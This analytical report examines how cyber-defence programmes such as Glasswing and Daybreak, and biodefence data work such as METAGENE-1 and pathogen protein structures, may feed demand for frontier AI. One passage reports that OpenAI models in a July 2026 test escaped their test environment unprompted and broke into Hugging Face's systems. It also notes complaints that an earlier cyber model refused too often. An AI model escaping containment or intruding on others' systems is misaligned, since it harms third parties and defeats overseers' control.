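Confidentiality agreements are easier to enforce because they cover specific information, such as unpublished test questions or what a lab told a forecaster in private. They would address part of the critics' worry about trust, but they wouldn't stop anyone from using general skills, which appear to be most of what the Mechanize founders took with them.

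### Paying people to stay

Higher pay doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and it might keep people who like defensive work but can't afford to ignore an offer from a lab. It would help most where the pay gap is modest, as with a young researcher living from one short grant to the next. A longer contract might be worth as much to that person as a raise.

Charities can't compete for the most sought-after people, however. Coefficient's grant to Epoch in October 2026 was about half of what Google was reportedly willing to pay for each person at Mechanize. Google's price included a licence and the investors' share, so it isn't a salary, but the gap is still very large. American tax law also limits charities to paying reasonable compensation, although they may use salaries at similar companies as a guide. If many safety organisations raised pay at once, some of the money would only raise the wages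 of the same few researchers, as Goolsbee found for engineers.

Higher pay would probably not have kept the founders of Mechanize at Epoch. They believed that automating the economy would make people much richer, and that the danger was smaller than their critics claimed. One of their investors later said he had helped persuade them that a non-profit was the wrong kind of organisation for what they wanted to do.

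## Project Glasswing and Daybreak: cyber defence as a market for frontier models

Frontier labs can outbid charities for staff because customers and investors pay so much for general models. In 2026 the labs also began to seek customers among the people who protect computer systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give these defenders access to strong models, some of it free and some of it paid. Both programmes could therefore indirectly advance offence by increasing demand for frontier models.

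### Who takes part and what they pay

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic offered the model to organisations whose software many others depend on and decided not to release it to the public.

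Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised them all up to $100 million in usage credits, and gave $4 million in cash to groups that support or secure open-source software. When the credits end, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

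In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. In August, Anthropic set aside another $35 million in credits for open-source security. It also began running Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code, on the newer Mythos 5.

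On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest of three access tiers for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that only customers with paid accounts can join. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, which covers work such as investigating break-ins and checking whether reported flaws are real. The two higher tiers allow authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and have limits of 75 and 25 users. Prices have also fallen, with Mythos 5.2 starting at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than the earlier Mythos Preview.

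OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 with partners such as Cisco, Cloudflare and Oracle. At first, organisations had to request a scan or speak to OpenAI's sales staff (The Next Web, 2026). Since August there have been two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for that work.

By 3 September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. That day, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help defenders with small budgets, starting in the United States (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The company gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers, and wants them to use the money within six months.

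OpenAI has not made entirely clear what the $1 billion buys. It first describes the money as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, then as subsidised access alone. Its *Daybreak* product page calls it "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". If access is subsidised, recipients might still pay part of the price. The September announcement doesn't give Daybreak's normal price, so outsiders can't work out how much use $1 billion represents.

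### The August letter and the October blueprint

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarises it as a warning that organisations have only months to prepare. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to make security an immediate priority. It asks governments to fund defence for essential services that lack staff or money, and to speed up the programmes that give trusted defenders access to AI. It also asks AI companies to contribute models, training and "significant funding".

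Many of the signatories would gain from higher spending. Besides the labs, the OpenAI list includes dozens of security companies, the chip makers AMD and Micron, and Scale AI, which sells training data. But it includes Citi, Visa and General Motors too, which would mostly be paying for the spending rather than gaining from it. Their support suggests that the letter was more than an advertisement.

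OpenAI followed on 21 October with a blueprint for governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company argues that defenders have a brief advantage, which it calls the "defender's window", before strong attack capabilities become widely available. It wants governments to require AI developers, users, and companies that host or deploy models to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity and put advanced AI into defenders' hands.

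If governments took that advice, they could become much larger customers than any charity. Neither document commits anyone to buy a set amount, so the labs don't yet have anything like the guaranteed order IBM had for SAGE. A subsidy for thousands of hospitals and water companies would come closer to that guarantee.

### Why credits are a cost

The free credits are an expense for Anthropic, which receives no money when partners spend them but still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run the model. Their face value of $100 million is about 0.2% of the $47 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic stated in May 2026. Even if partners had paid for all the credits, the money would hardly have affected the company's plans.

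The $100 million face value also overstates Anthropic's cost. If partners send the model nine tokens for every one it writes, they pay an average of $35 per million tokens at the Mythos Preview price, so $100 million buys about 2.9 trillion tokens. The same number would cost $32 million at the Mythos 5.2 price. Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower than either figure, because it aims to sell at a profit.

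Credits can still bring in money later if they turn recipients into customers. Let G be the value of the credits at the normal price and c the share of that price that it costs the lab to run the model. The credits cost the lab cG. Each dollar of later sales leaves 1 − c after running costs, so the lab recovers its outlay once the recipients have bought an extra

P = cG / (1 − c)

If running the model costs the lab half of the price it charges, the lab recovers the cost of $100 million in credits after $100 million in extra sales, meaning sales it wouldn't have made without the credits. If running the model costs a quarter of the price, about $33 million in extra sales is enough.

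As in the earlier example of the defensive grant, the lab loses resources first. Scanning code for free takes money and chips that Anthropic could have used for training, which adds to displacement (D). The spillover comes later, from partners who stay on as paying customers.

OpenAI's pledge is much larger relative to its revenue. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, put the company's revenue at an annual rate of more than $40 billion, or about $20 billion in six months. A subsidy of $1 billion over that period would equal about 5% of revenue. If recipients use it all, Daybreak could noticeably reduce the computing power OpenAI has for other things. But if OpenAI is spending this much on potential customers, it probably expects to earn a good deal from them.

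### How much defenders might bring in

Dotan and colleagues wrote in September that it was unclear how much revenue the big labs could earn from cybersecurity. Even the labs may find this revenue hard to measure. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company bills Claude Security scans as ordinary token use under a customer's existing plan. A programmer who asks Claude to check new code for flaws is buying both coding help and security, and the bill may not separate the two.

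The table therefore shows a range for a lab with revenue of $47 billion a year. It assumes that half of the security revenue is money the lab would not otherwise have earned. The last two columns use elasticities of 0.22, the lowest in Acemoglu and Linn's drug study, and 1, the value their model predicts.

| Share of revenue from security | Security revenue | Increase over revenue without it | Extra progress in a year at 0.22 | Extra progress in a year at 1 |
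|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | 0.5% | 10 hours | 2 days |
| 5% | $2.4 billion | 2.6% | 2 days | 9 days |
| 15% | $7.1 billion | 8.1% | 6½ days | 30 days |

*Progress at that lab only. The shares are hypothetical.*

A share of 1% looks easy to reach. If Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations provided all of it, each would have to spend about $2.4 million a year. At an average of $35 per million tokens, that buys 67 billion tokens, fewer than Team Atlanta used from one OpenAI model while preparing for the AI Cyber Challenge. A 15% share would require each organisation to spend $35 million a year, so Anthropic would need many more customers, or security companies that resell its models.

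The share of revenue that is additional may be higher than the assumed half. Dotan and colleagues quote the co-founder of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, who uses the models to replace some of the work of expensive security consultants. The co-founder of another start-up now pays for continuous security monitoring, which used to cost too much to be worthwhile. Dotan and colleagues also cite a report in The Information that companies are moving security budgets from older software to AI tools. In each case, the labs gain money that would otherwise have gone to businesses outside AI or not been spent.

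Some of that revenue may not last. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the flaws the models find are in old systems. Spending could jump while companies fix decades of code, then fall once fewer flaws remain. OpenAI seems to expect longer-term growth. It held a separate cybersecurity session on the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has been promoting AI defence to electricity companies.

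Expected revenue can help a lab raise money before any customer pays. Dotan and colleagues note that both labs need to keep growing quickly before they go public, and that there are signs that coding alone may not sustain that growth. Suppose, for illustration, that investors value a lab at 20 times its annual revenue and come to expect another $1 billion a year from defenders. The lab's value rises by $20 billion, and selling 5% of its shares then raises an extra $1 billion for chips and staff. Investors could lower their expectations just as quickly.

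### Money that passes through security companies

Many defenders will pay a lab indirectly, through companies that use its models, without having an account there. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme for companies that build its models into their products and services, including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. The partner keeps access to the model and gives its customers the results. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which Mythos runs in the background and the customer might see only a list of suggested fixes. The security company Sophos is in both programmes and is working to build the two labs' models into its products.

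A security start-up that rents a frontier model passes money on to the lab in the same way. If it charges a hospital group $200,000 a year for network security testing and spends $60,000 of that on tokens, the lab receives 30% of the fee. A young company trying to win customers may even spend more on tokens than it charges them, and cover the difference with investors' money.

This makes it hard for a funder to see when its grants add to demand for frontier models. A charity might refuse to give money to OpenAI or Anthropic, then give a grant to a security company that spends a third of it on those two companies' models. The charity could ask the security company which models it uses and how much it spends on them.

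The labs also give some money to security companies. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security, including work by Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's competition. By the time OpenAI published the results of its joint project with Trail of Bits, the project had examined 65 pieces of open-source software and reported 1,885 possible problems.

### What the labs build for defenders

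Customers give a lab revenue to do more of what it already does, but they can also change what it works on. The best evidence of this is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released to approved Daybreak users in August. OpenAI made it by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports mixed results for the specialised model. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests building working attacks, and on an internal test of finding serious new flaws. Sol did better on another internal test, which also scored the quality of written reports, and on ExploitBench, which asks for full attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Sol's lead on ExploitBench narrowed when both models could take 600 steps instead of 300.

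The specialised training had a much clearer effect on refusals. OpenAI tested its models with requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges. Sol carried out 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model, carried out 57.3%, and security researchers complained that it still refused too often. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0%. OpenAI therefore adapted the model to its customers mostly by making it less likely to refuse tasks that the general model could already do.

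Making a model more willing to help with attacks is dangerous if the wrong person gets access to it, but that would be direct dual use. The spillover would be indirect if OpenAI used the same data or training environments to make its next general model better at attacks. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI writes that it is investing in making its models better at defensive security work, and acknowledges that defence and offence often use the same methods. It doesn't say there how much of that training goes into its general models.

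Anthropic's models are harder to separate, because Mythos 5.2 and the general-purpose Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Any improvement Anthropic makes to that model for security customers is also in Fable, behind filters meant to block dangerous requests, so the spillover depends on how well those filters work. In early June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Fable 5 with deliberately cautious filters, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

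The benchmark scores don't show that Anthropic concentrated on security, because nearly everything else improved too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that the score on a test of cyber scenarios rose from 61.7% to 76.3% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Over the same period, the general model's score rose from 32.4% to 49.1% on a coding test, from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts and from 27.6% to 64.9% on controlling simulated robots. Anthropic also describes the first Mythos model's strength in security as "a direct result" of its broader coding ability.

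Customers were already paying the labs to improve their models at ordinary programming. Defenders add to that demand, so their effect on general models may be modest until they account for a larger share of revenue. They are more likely to change security-specific work, where they are the main legitimate customers. Another sign of this is that Microsoft trained MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to sell to defenders.

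### Selling protection against their own models

Critics accuse the labs of selling protection against a danger they helped to create. Dotan and colleagues wrote that companies may have little choice but to buy "solutions from the people who caused the problem". They added that the current alarm about AI helps sell cyber-defence tools, even if OpenAI's warnings are sincere.

An OpenAI test in July 2026 gave the critics a strong example. The company had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could attack computer systems. Without being told to, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. Hugging Face later signed the August letter alongside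 OpenAI.

The labs also decide who gets protection first. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets a new model early can advertise better products than its competitors, so both labs can influence which security companies succeed. This gives the companies a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, and perhaps to be careful about criticising them.

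The charge is less fair to the labs because they did not write most of the faulty software, and criminals were exploiting it long before language models existed. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might already cost about $500 billion a year, though it admits that the figure is hard to estimate. The labs are responsible only for the part of the danger that comes from making flaws easier to find and exploit.

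Anthropic replies that attackers will get such models anyway. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning that month. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* quotes their statement that the timeline "is not years, it is months", but notes that outside experts did not think the models posed an entirely new kind of threat. Sasha Baker, who leads national security policy at OpenAI, argues in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that attackers don't need the newest models because mid-range ones already help them.

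Anthropic was right that others would follow quickly. By early August, OpenAI was delaying Astra because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But OpenAI also sells protection, so this example doesn't show that attackers would have had such models soon if both labs had held back. Ngo made the same objection to safety researchers who said that somebody else would have done their work.

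The reply is a much stronger argument for giving defenders early access than for building the models in the first place. Once Mythos Preview existed, letting maintainers use it before attackers had anything similar was clearly better than leaving the flaws in place. But whether the public is safer than it would have been with slower progress depends on how fast defenders can use their head start.

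Suppose that competition between the labs gives defenders a powerful model in April 2026 and attackers an equally powerful one in April 2027. With slower progress, both sides would have received it in April 2028. Competition therefore gives defenders one year of work with the model before the attacks begin, instead of two years without it. This leaves them better prepared only if the model more than doubles how much they can fix in a year, and even then the attacks start a year sooner.

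Defenders can find flaws more than twice as fast. By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Fixing them is slower, and Anthropic now considers checking, reporting and repairing flaws the main bottleneck. OpenAI's figures for open-source software show the same problem. Its project with Trail of Bits had produced 661 repairs for 1,885 reported problems. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the repairs, equivalent to 24% of the reported problems. Some of the reports were probably mistaken or trivial, and others may have been recent, so the share of real flaws that maintainers eventually fix should be higher.

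The US National Academies expect AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, but think it could favour defenders later if governments and companies invest enough, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. They think restricting access to the most advanced models may give defenders time, but that long-term security will depend more on building systems that can withstand attacks. That is a reasonable argument for Glasswing's restrictions and for using that time to make repairs.

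### Smaller, open and specialised models

Defenders could weaken the demand channel by buying less from frontier labs. The August letter recommends frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper ones for checking large amounts of software. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the letter, so this advice is unlikely to be bad.

OpenSSF's tests on flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge give a rough idea of what defenders would lose. An agent using the open Chinese model GLM-5.1 made a sixth fewer repairs than one using Claude Opus 4.6, at about a fifth of the cost per attempt. A defender with a fixed budget could make about five times as many attempts with GLM and might fix more flaws overall. But the organisers had published all of the flaws in these tests, and newer models such as Mythos can find flaws that nobody had noticed for decades. An attacker with a frontier model may look for the flaws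 that a defender's cheaper model missed.

Open models have another advantage for defenders, because nobody can switch them off. In June, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over fears that foreign adversaries might misuse them. Anthropic later restored access, but in the meantime a hospital that relied on either model would have needed a replacement, while an open model on the hospital's own computers would have kept working.

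Paying for open models could also help attackers, because the developer may use the money to build a stronger successor that criminals could download and run without identity checks. Each dollar might then have a higher relevance to offence (R) than a dollar paid to a lab that restricts access. The effect is smaller if the defender runs the model on its own machines and pays the developer nothing, although doing so still adds to the demand for chips.

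Specialised models reduce the spillover only if the money goes to a company that doesn't build frontier models. GPT-5.6-Cyber is specialised, but customers who choose it still pay OpenAI, and OpenAI had to build a general model first. Buying from a small company that trained its own model for one task, such as checking patches, would do more to keep defensive spending from funding frontier development. That company would probably start from somebody else's open model, because training one from scratch costs too much.

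Defenders can also combine models. Microsoft, for example, gives most tasks to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and the hardest to an OpenAI model. Suppose a bank moves the easiest 90% of its tasks from a frontier model to a small one, and each remaining task costs five times as much as an easy one did. Its spending on the frontier model falls by only 64%. The bank could lose little protection if it can tell which tasks are hard. If it can't, the small model will miss some serious flaws, and the bank won't know to check for them again.

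Some of the most useful security spending involves no AI. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray recommends that organisations first learn what systems they have, which of them are exposed, and how to install updates quickly. He compares buying AI without doing this to getting a robot guard dog for an unlocked door. An organisation that hires someone to install updates pays the labs nothing and may gain more protection than from another scan, especially if it has a long list of known flaws to fix.

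A water company can spend free Daybreak credits only on OpenAI's products, even if it most needs a technician or new equipment. Governments could instead give the company money to spend on staff, repairs or any approved model. This would probably send less money to frontier labs for the same protection. But it would take longer to arrange than accepting credits OpenAI already offers, and some water companies may be attacked before the money arrives.

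## Pandemic monitoring and protein structures: open data from biodefence

Cyber defenders often need the general models that frontier labs already sell. Biodefence groups spend much more of their money on laboratory work, and they often publish the resulting data. Two such projects have since become connected with AI. One sequences genetic material in sewage to look for new epidemics, and the other worked out the shapes of proteins from dangerous microbes.

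### A model trained on wastewater

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) is a project of SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit. Its laboratories use metagenomic sequencing to read short fragments of whatever DNA and RNA a wastewater sample contains. Because the method doesn't target any particular organism, it could detect a virus nobody was expecting.

In January 2025 researchers from the NAO, the University of Southern California and the company Prime Intellect released METAGENE-1, an AI model trained on this kind of data. They trained it on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, from samples collected over six months in cities in California and Missouri (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025, *METAGENE-1*). Standard software matched about 55% of the fragments to bacteria and 2% to viruses, and could not identify 41%. The model has 7 billion parameters and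 the same basic design as Meta's language model Llama 2, but it predicts the next piece of a genetic sequence instead of the next piece of text.

Prime Intellect, a general AI company, announced a marketplace for computing power in July 2024 and a language model with 10 billion parameters that November. It supplied the computing for METAGENE-1, which was trained on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so at the speed Liu and colleagues report, the job needed about two weeks. At a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $32,000. The effect through demand is therefore close to zero, and so is the displacement of other work from using those chips.

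Liu and colleagues don't say who paid for the data. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) names Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder) as its main funder in *CASPER*, a late-2025 description of its monitoring network. Open Philanthropy had supported the NAO since August 2023, so it probably paid for much of the sequencing. A further grant of $3.43 million came too late to fund that work, since Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) dates the grant to February 2025.

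Wastewater monitoring has few buyers. The NAO's network took samples from twenty cities in October 2025, and its public fundraising campaign a year earlier raised $17,000. Even if every large American city joined, most of the money would probably go to collecting samples and sequencing them, not to AI.

The technical knowledge mostly went from general AI into biology. The team borrowed Llama's design, methods for keeping training stable and software for dividing the work among chips. Prime Intellect's engineers may have learned something from training over slow connections between machines, but the company had already published software for a harder version of that problem in July 2024.

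### Detection in tests and in practice

To test METAGENE-1, Liu and colleagues built four datasets from wastewater sequences they had kept out of its training. For each dataset, they trained several models on 1,600 labelled examples, then tested how well each model separated human pathogens from everything else in another 2,000. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, METAGENE-1 averaged 93.0. The next best model, DNABERT-2, averaged 87.9.

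METAGENE-1 had an advantage because it had already been trained on sequences from similar wastewater. The labels also came from existing software that compared each sequence with known viruses. The result therefore shows that METAGENE-1 can learn to detect what older methods detect, but not that it would detect a new virus. In a separate test, the model could distinguish wastewater sequences from human, mouse and random ones, but a new virus in sewage might be much harder to pick out than mouse DNA.

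The NAO wrote in *NAO updates January 2025* (2025) that its collaborators were still exploring how to use METAGENE-1 for detection. The NAO's own working detector looked for unexpected joins between sequences, which can be a sign of genetic engineering. The NAO was about to add a second detector that watches for known viruses becoming more common. The description from late 2025 covers alerts for known pathogens and the search for engineered sequences, but doesn't mention METAGENE-1. The model may therefore have given the public little protection so far, although anyone can download it. Moulange complained about this kind of gap between building a tool and using it.

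### Releasing the weights

Liu and colleagues published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They acknowledged that genomic models, especially larger ones, might help someone design harmful genetic sequences, but judged the risk from METAGENE-1 to be minimal. It was trained mainly on short genetic fragments, and it can handle only about 2,300 letters at a time, which is shorter than almost any viral genome. Other open models of the same size already existed. The team committed to thorough safety tests before releasing a more capable successor.

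Prime Intellect's announcement, *METAGENE-1* (2025), adds that the release should help research on scientific AI models more generally. Some spillover into other biological models was therefore intended.

The documented reuse is modest. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 genomic models, including METAGENE-1, on 100 tasks. METAGENE-1 came third at recognising enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. The paper does not name it among the leaders on viruses, although they were closer to its purpose. The study tested the model but did not build a new one from it.

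Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) wanted to find antibiotic-resistance genes in mixed genetic samples, a use very close to the one METAGENE-1 was made for. They cited METAGENE-1 in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* but chose Evo 2, an open DNA model trained on all the main branches of life. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, people downloaded that model over 100,000 times and cited its paper more than 200 times in about a year. METAGENE-1's download page had 26 likes about three months after its release. Likes and downloads measure different things, but the gap suggests that METAGENE-1 has had far fewer users.

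Other developers have built larger models of this type. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* presents EDEN, a family of models with up to 28 billion parameters, trained on 9.7 trillion letters of microbial genetic sequence. The largest has four times as many parameters as METAGENE-1. EDEN's developers also found that a Llama-style design worked best, but there is no sign that they got the idea from METAGENE-1. The additional share (A) for the model itself therefore looks small.

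A could be higher for the wastewater data. The Nucleic Acid Observatory believed it had produced most of the world's metagenomic sequencing of wastewater, and much of this data is now public, so another developer could train on it without using METAGENE-1.

The narrow data probably limit how far such training carries over to the rest of biology. Ledneva and colleagues compared a model trained only on microbes with two otherwise similar models trained on a wider range of species. The microbial model scored 0.084 lower on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it fell furthest behind on tasks about the genes of complex organisms. METAGENE-1 did better than this comparison suggests. In its developers' own tests, it got the top score on 13 of 28 tasks that used the genomes of known species. But the team had added human and other genomes during the last 9% of training, which may explain part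 of that success.

### Protein structures from dangerous microbes

The second project began in 2007, when the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases set up two centres to study proteins from human pathogens. A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space. Drug designers use it to find places where a small molecule could attach and stop the protein from working. The Seattle centre aimed to work out 75 to 100 structures a year, according to *Gene design, cloning and protein-expression methods for high-value targets*.

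Both centres deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures shared by scientists worldwide. DeepMind later trained AlphaFold on the archive to predict a protein's structure from its genetic sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold won CASP14, a regular contest for such programs, by a wide margin.

Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, credit 1,359 structures to their own centre and 1,355 to the one in Seattle, 2,714 in total. They estimate that similar programmes worldwide, mostly devoted to basic biology, had produced more than 14,000. They argue that the unusual structures from these programmes provided training data that "enormously improved" the predictions in CASP14.

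The two centres contributed a small share of the archive. Annual deposits rose from 2,814 in 2001 to 10,819 in 2016. If deposits grew steadily between those years and then stayed level until 2020, scientists deposited about 152,000 structures over the two decades, 1.8% of them from the centres. The centres' share of the whole archive was even lower, because the archive also held structures from before 2001.

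A simple count may understate their value, since a model learns more from a structure unlike any other than from the fiftieth version of a familiar one. *Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures* reports that in 2014 all structural genomics programmes together accounted for 14% of the archive but 25% of its non-redundant entries. Their structures were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to be non-redundant as the average entry. The table shows how long the archive would have needed, at the 2016 rate of deposits, to make up for the loss of each contribution.

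| Missing contribution | Structures | Delay by simple count | Delay if 1.8 times as distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle centre | 1,355 | 6½ weeks | 12 weeks |
| Both infectious-disease centres | 2,714 | 3 months | 5 months |
| All structural genomics programmes | 14,000 | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 4 months |

Even five months probably overstates how much AlphaFold depended on the two centres. Other scientists had requested more than half of the centres' structures, and some would have found another way to get them. DeepMind also can't have used structures that the centres published after it had trained AlphaFold for the contest. AlphaFold also learns from large collections of related protein sequences, which the centres did not produce. OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold, still worked well on new proteins when its developers deliberately limited the size and variety of its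 training set.

AlphaFold would therefore almost certainly have succeeded without the two centres, though it might have been slightly less accurate on a few groups of microbes. By 2011 the Seattle centre had supplied every structure in the archive for some little-studied genera, according to *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets*.

The table gives more support to Michalska and Joachimiak's claim about structural genomics as a whole. Losing a quarter of the distinctive entries could have mattered, especially in the archive's early years. The open-data rules also mattered, because as of 2014 almost 80% of the structures from these programmes had not appeared in a journal article. If the programmes had shared only what they wrote up, most of their structures would have been unavailable to DeepMind. But the programmes did mainly basic science, so only a small part of the credit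 belongs to biodefence funding.

### From biological models to attackers

A better biological model doesn't make general language models more capable. METAGENE-1 and AlphaFold work on biological sequences, and neither can write software, follow a plan or answer a question in English. AlphaFold's fame may have helped DeepMind recruit people who later worked on language models, but the two centres could be responsible for only a tiny part of that effect.

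Chatbots and biological models also raise different concerns about misuse. A general chatbot might help beginners by explaining things, but a specialised model such as METAGENE-1 can't, so it is mostly useful to people who already have training. Researchers who recently proposed restricting biological data discussed with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, both the risk that AI could make novices more capable and the risk that it could let experts do things they couldn't do before. One of the researchers, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, says in Briefly's *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts* that the concern isn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

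How much a biological model could help an expert depends on what it does. Scientists have already used Evo models to design the genome of a small virus that infects bacteria, in the hope of treating bacterial infections. Such models have a higher relevance to offence (R) than models that sort short fragments from sewage. But someone still has to make and test a computer design, and it may not work. Michalska and Joachimiak report that even well-funded structural genomics programmes had a fairly low success rate when they tried to produce proteins for study. An attacker would face similar practical problems with less equipment and help. Cyber attacks have no close equivalent to this laboratory bottleneck, because a model can write an attack and try it out within minutes.

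The bottleneck reduces but doesn't eliminate what an attacker gains from each improvement in biological models, and it could ease as laboratory work becomes cheaper or more automated. Because a successful attack could do enormous harm, even a small R may justify some precautions.

### Restricting a small part of the data

In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* then proposed sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in Science by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, develops the idea and calls on governments and research funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost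 everything else open and review the restrictions regularly.

The proposal mainly concerns new data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it escapes immunity. Researchers would get access to these data much as they now get access to sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that withholding viral data from training limits what a model can do with viruses. The protein model ESM3 did substantially worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left out viral proteins. The DNA model Evo 2 had a similar weakness after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, including people. But a model that is bad at viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines or recognising an outbreak.

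*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes controlling access to models instead. Developers would assess how risky a tool is, then check who wants to use it and why. A scheme like this could let developers train a model on hazardous data without giving everyone a copy of the model. It would have to start before release, since developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

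The main objection to data access controls is that openness made many of the defensive tools possible. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, praises both frameworks but asks how the data levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists had shared more than 1,200 protein structures from the COVID-19 virus by spring 2021, compared with about 20 from the first SARS virus between 2003 and 2007. Better methods and far more money explain part of that difference, but immediate sharing also let laboratories build on each other's results.

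The objection is strong against closing biological archives in general, but weaker against the narrow proposal, which would probably have left the wastewater data and most protein structures open. Restrictions are harder to judge when defenders need the data because it shows what makes a pathogen dangerous. For example, health officials had to know which mutations helped the COVID-19 virus spread or escape immunity, and such data could fall within the restricted levels. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss how their rules might work during an outbreak, but defenders also need to build and test their tools before one starts.

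Screening software has the same problem because it is trained on labelled examples. Guntoro and colleagues trained one detector on 7,325 genes that help bacteria cause disease, all from a public database. They built it for a hackathon, a short programming event, and might not have had time to apply for the data. A rule covering only viruses would not have affected them, but a similar team working on viruses might have needed approval. If approval took months, the delay could discourage volunteers more than it would a well-funded attacker.
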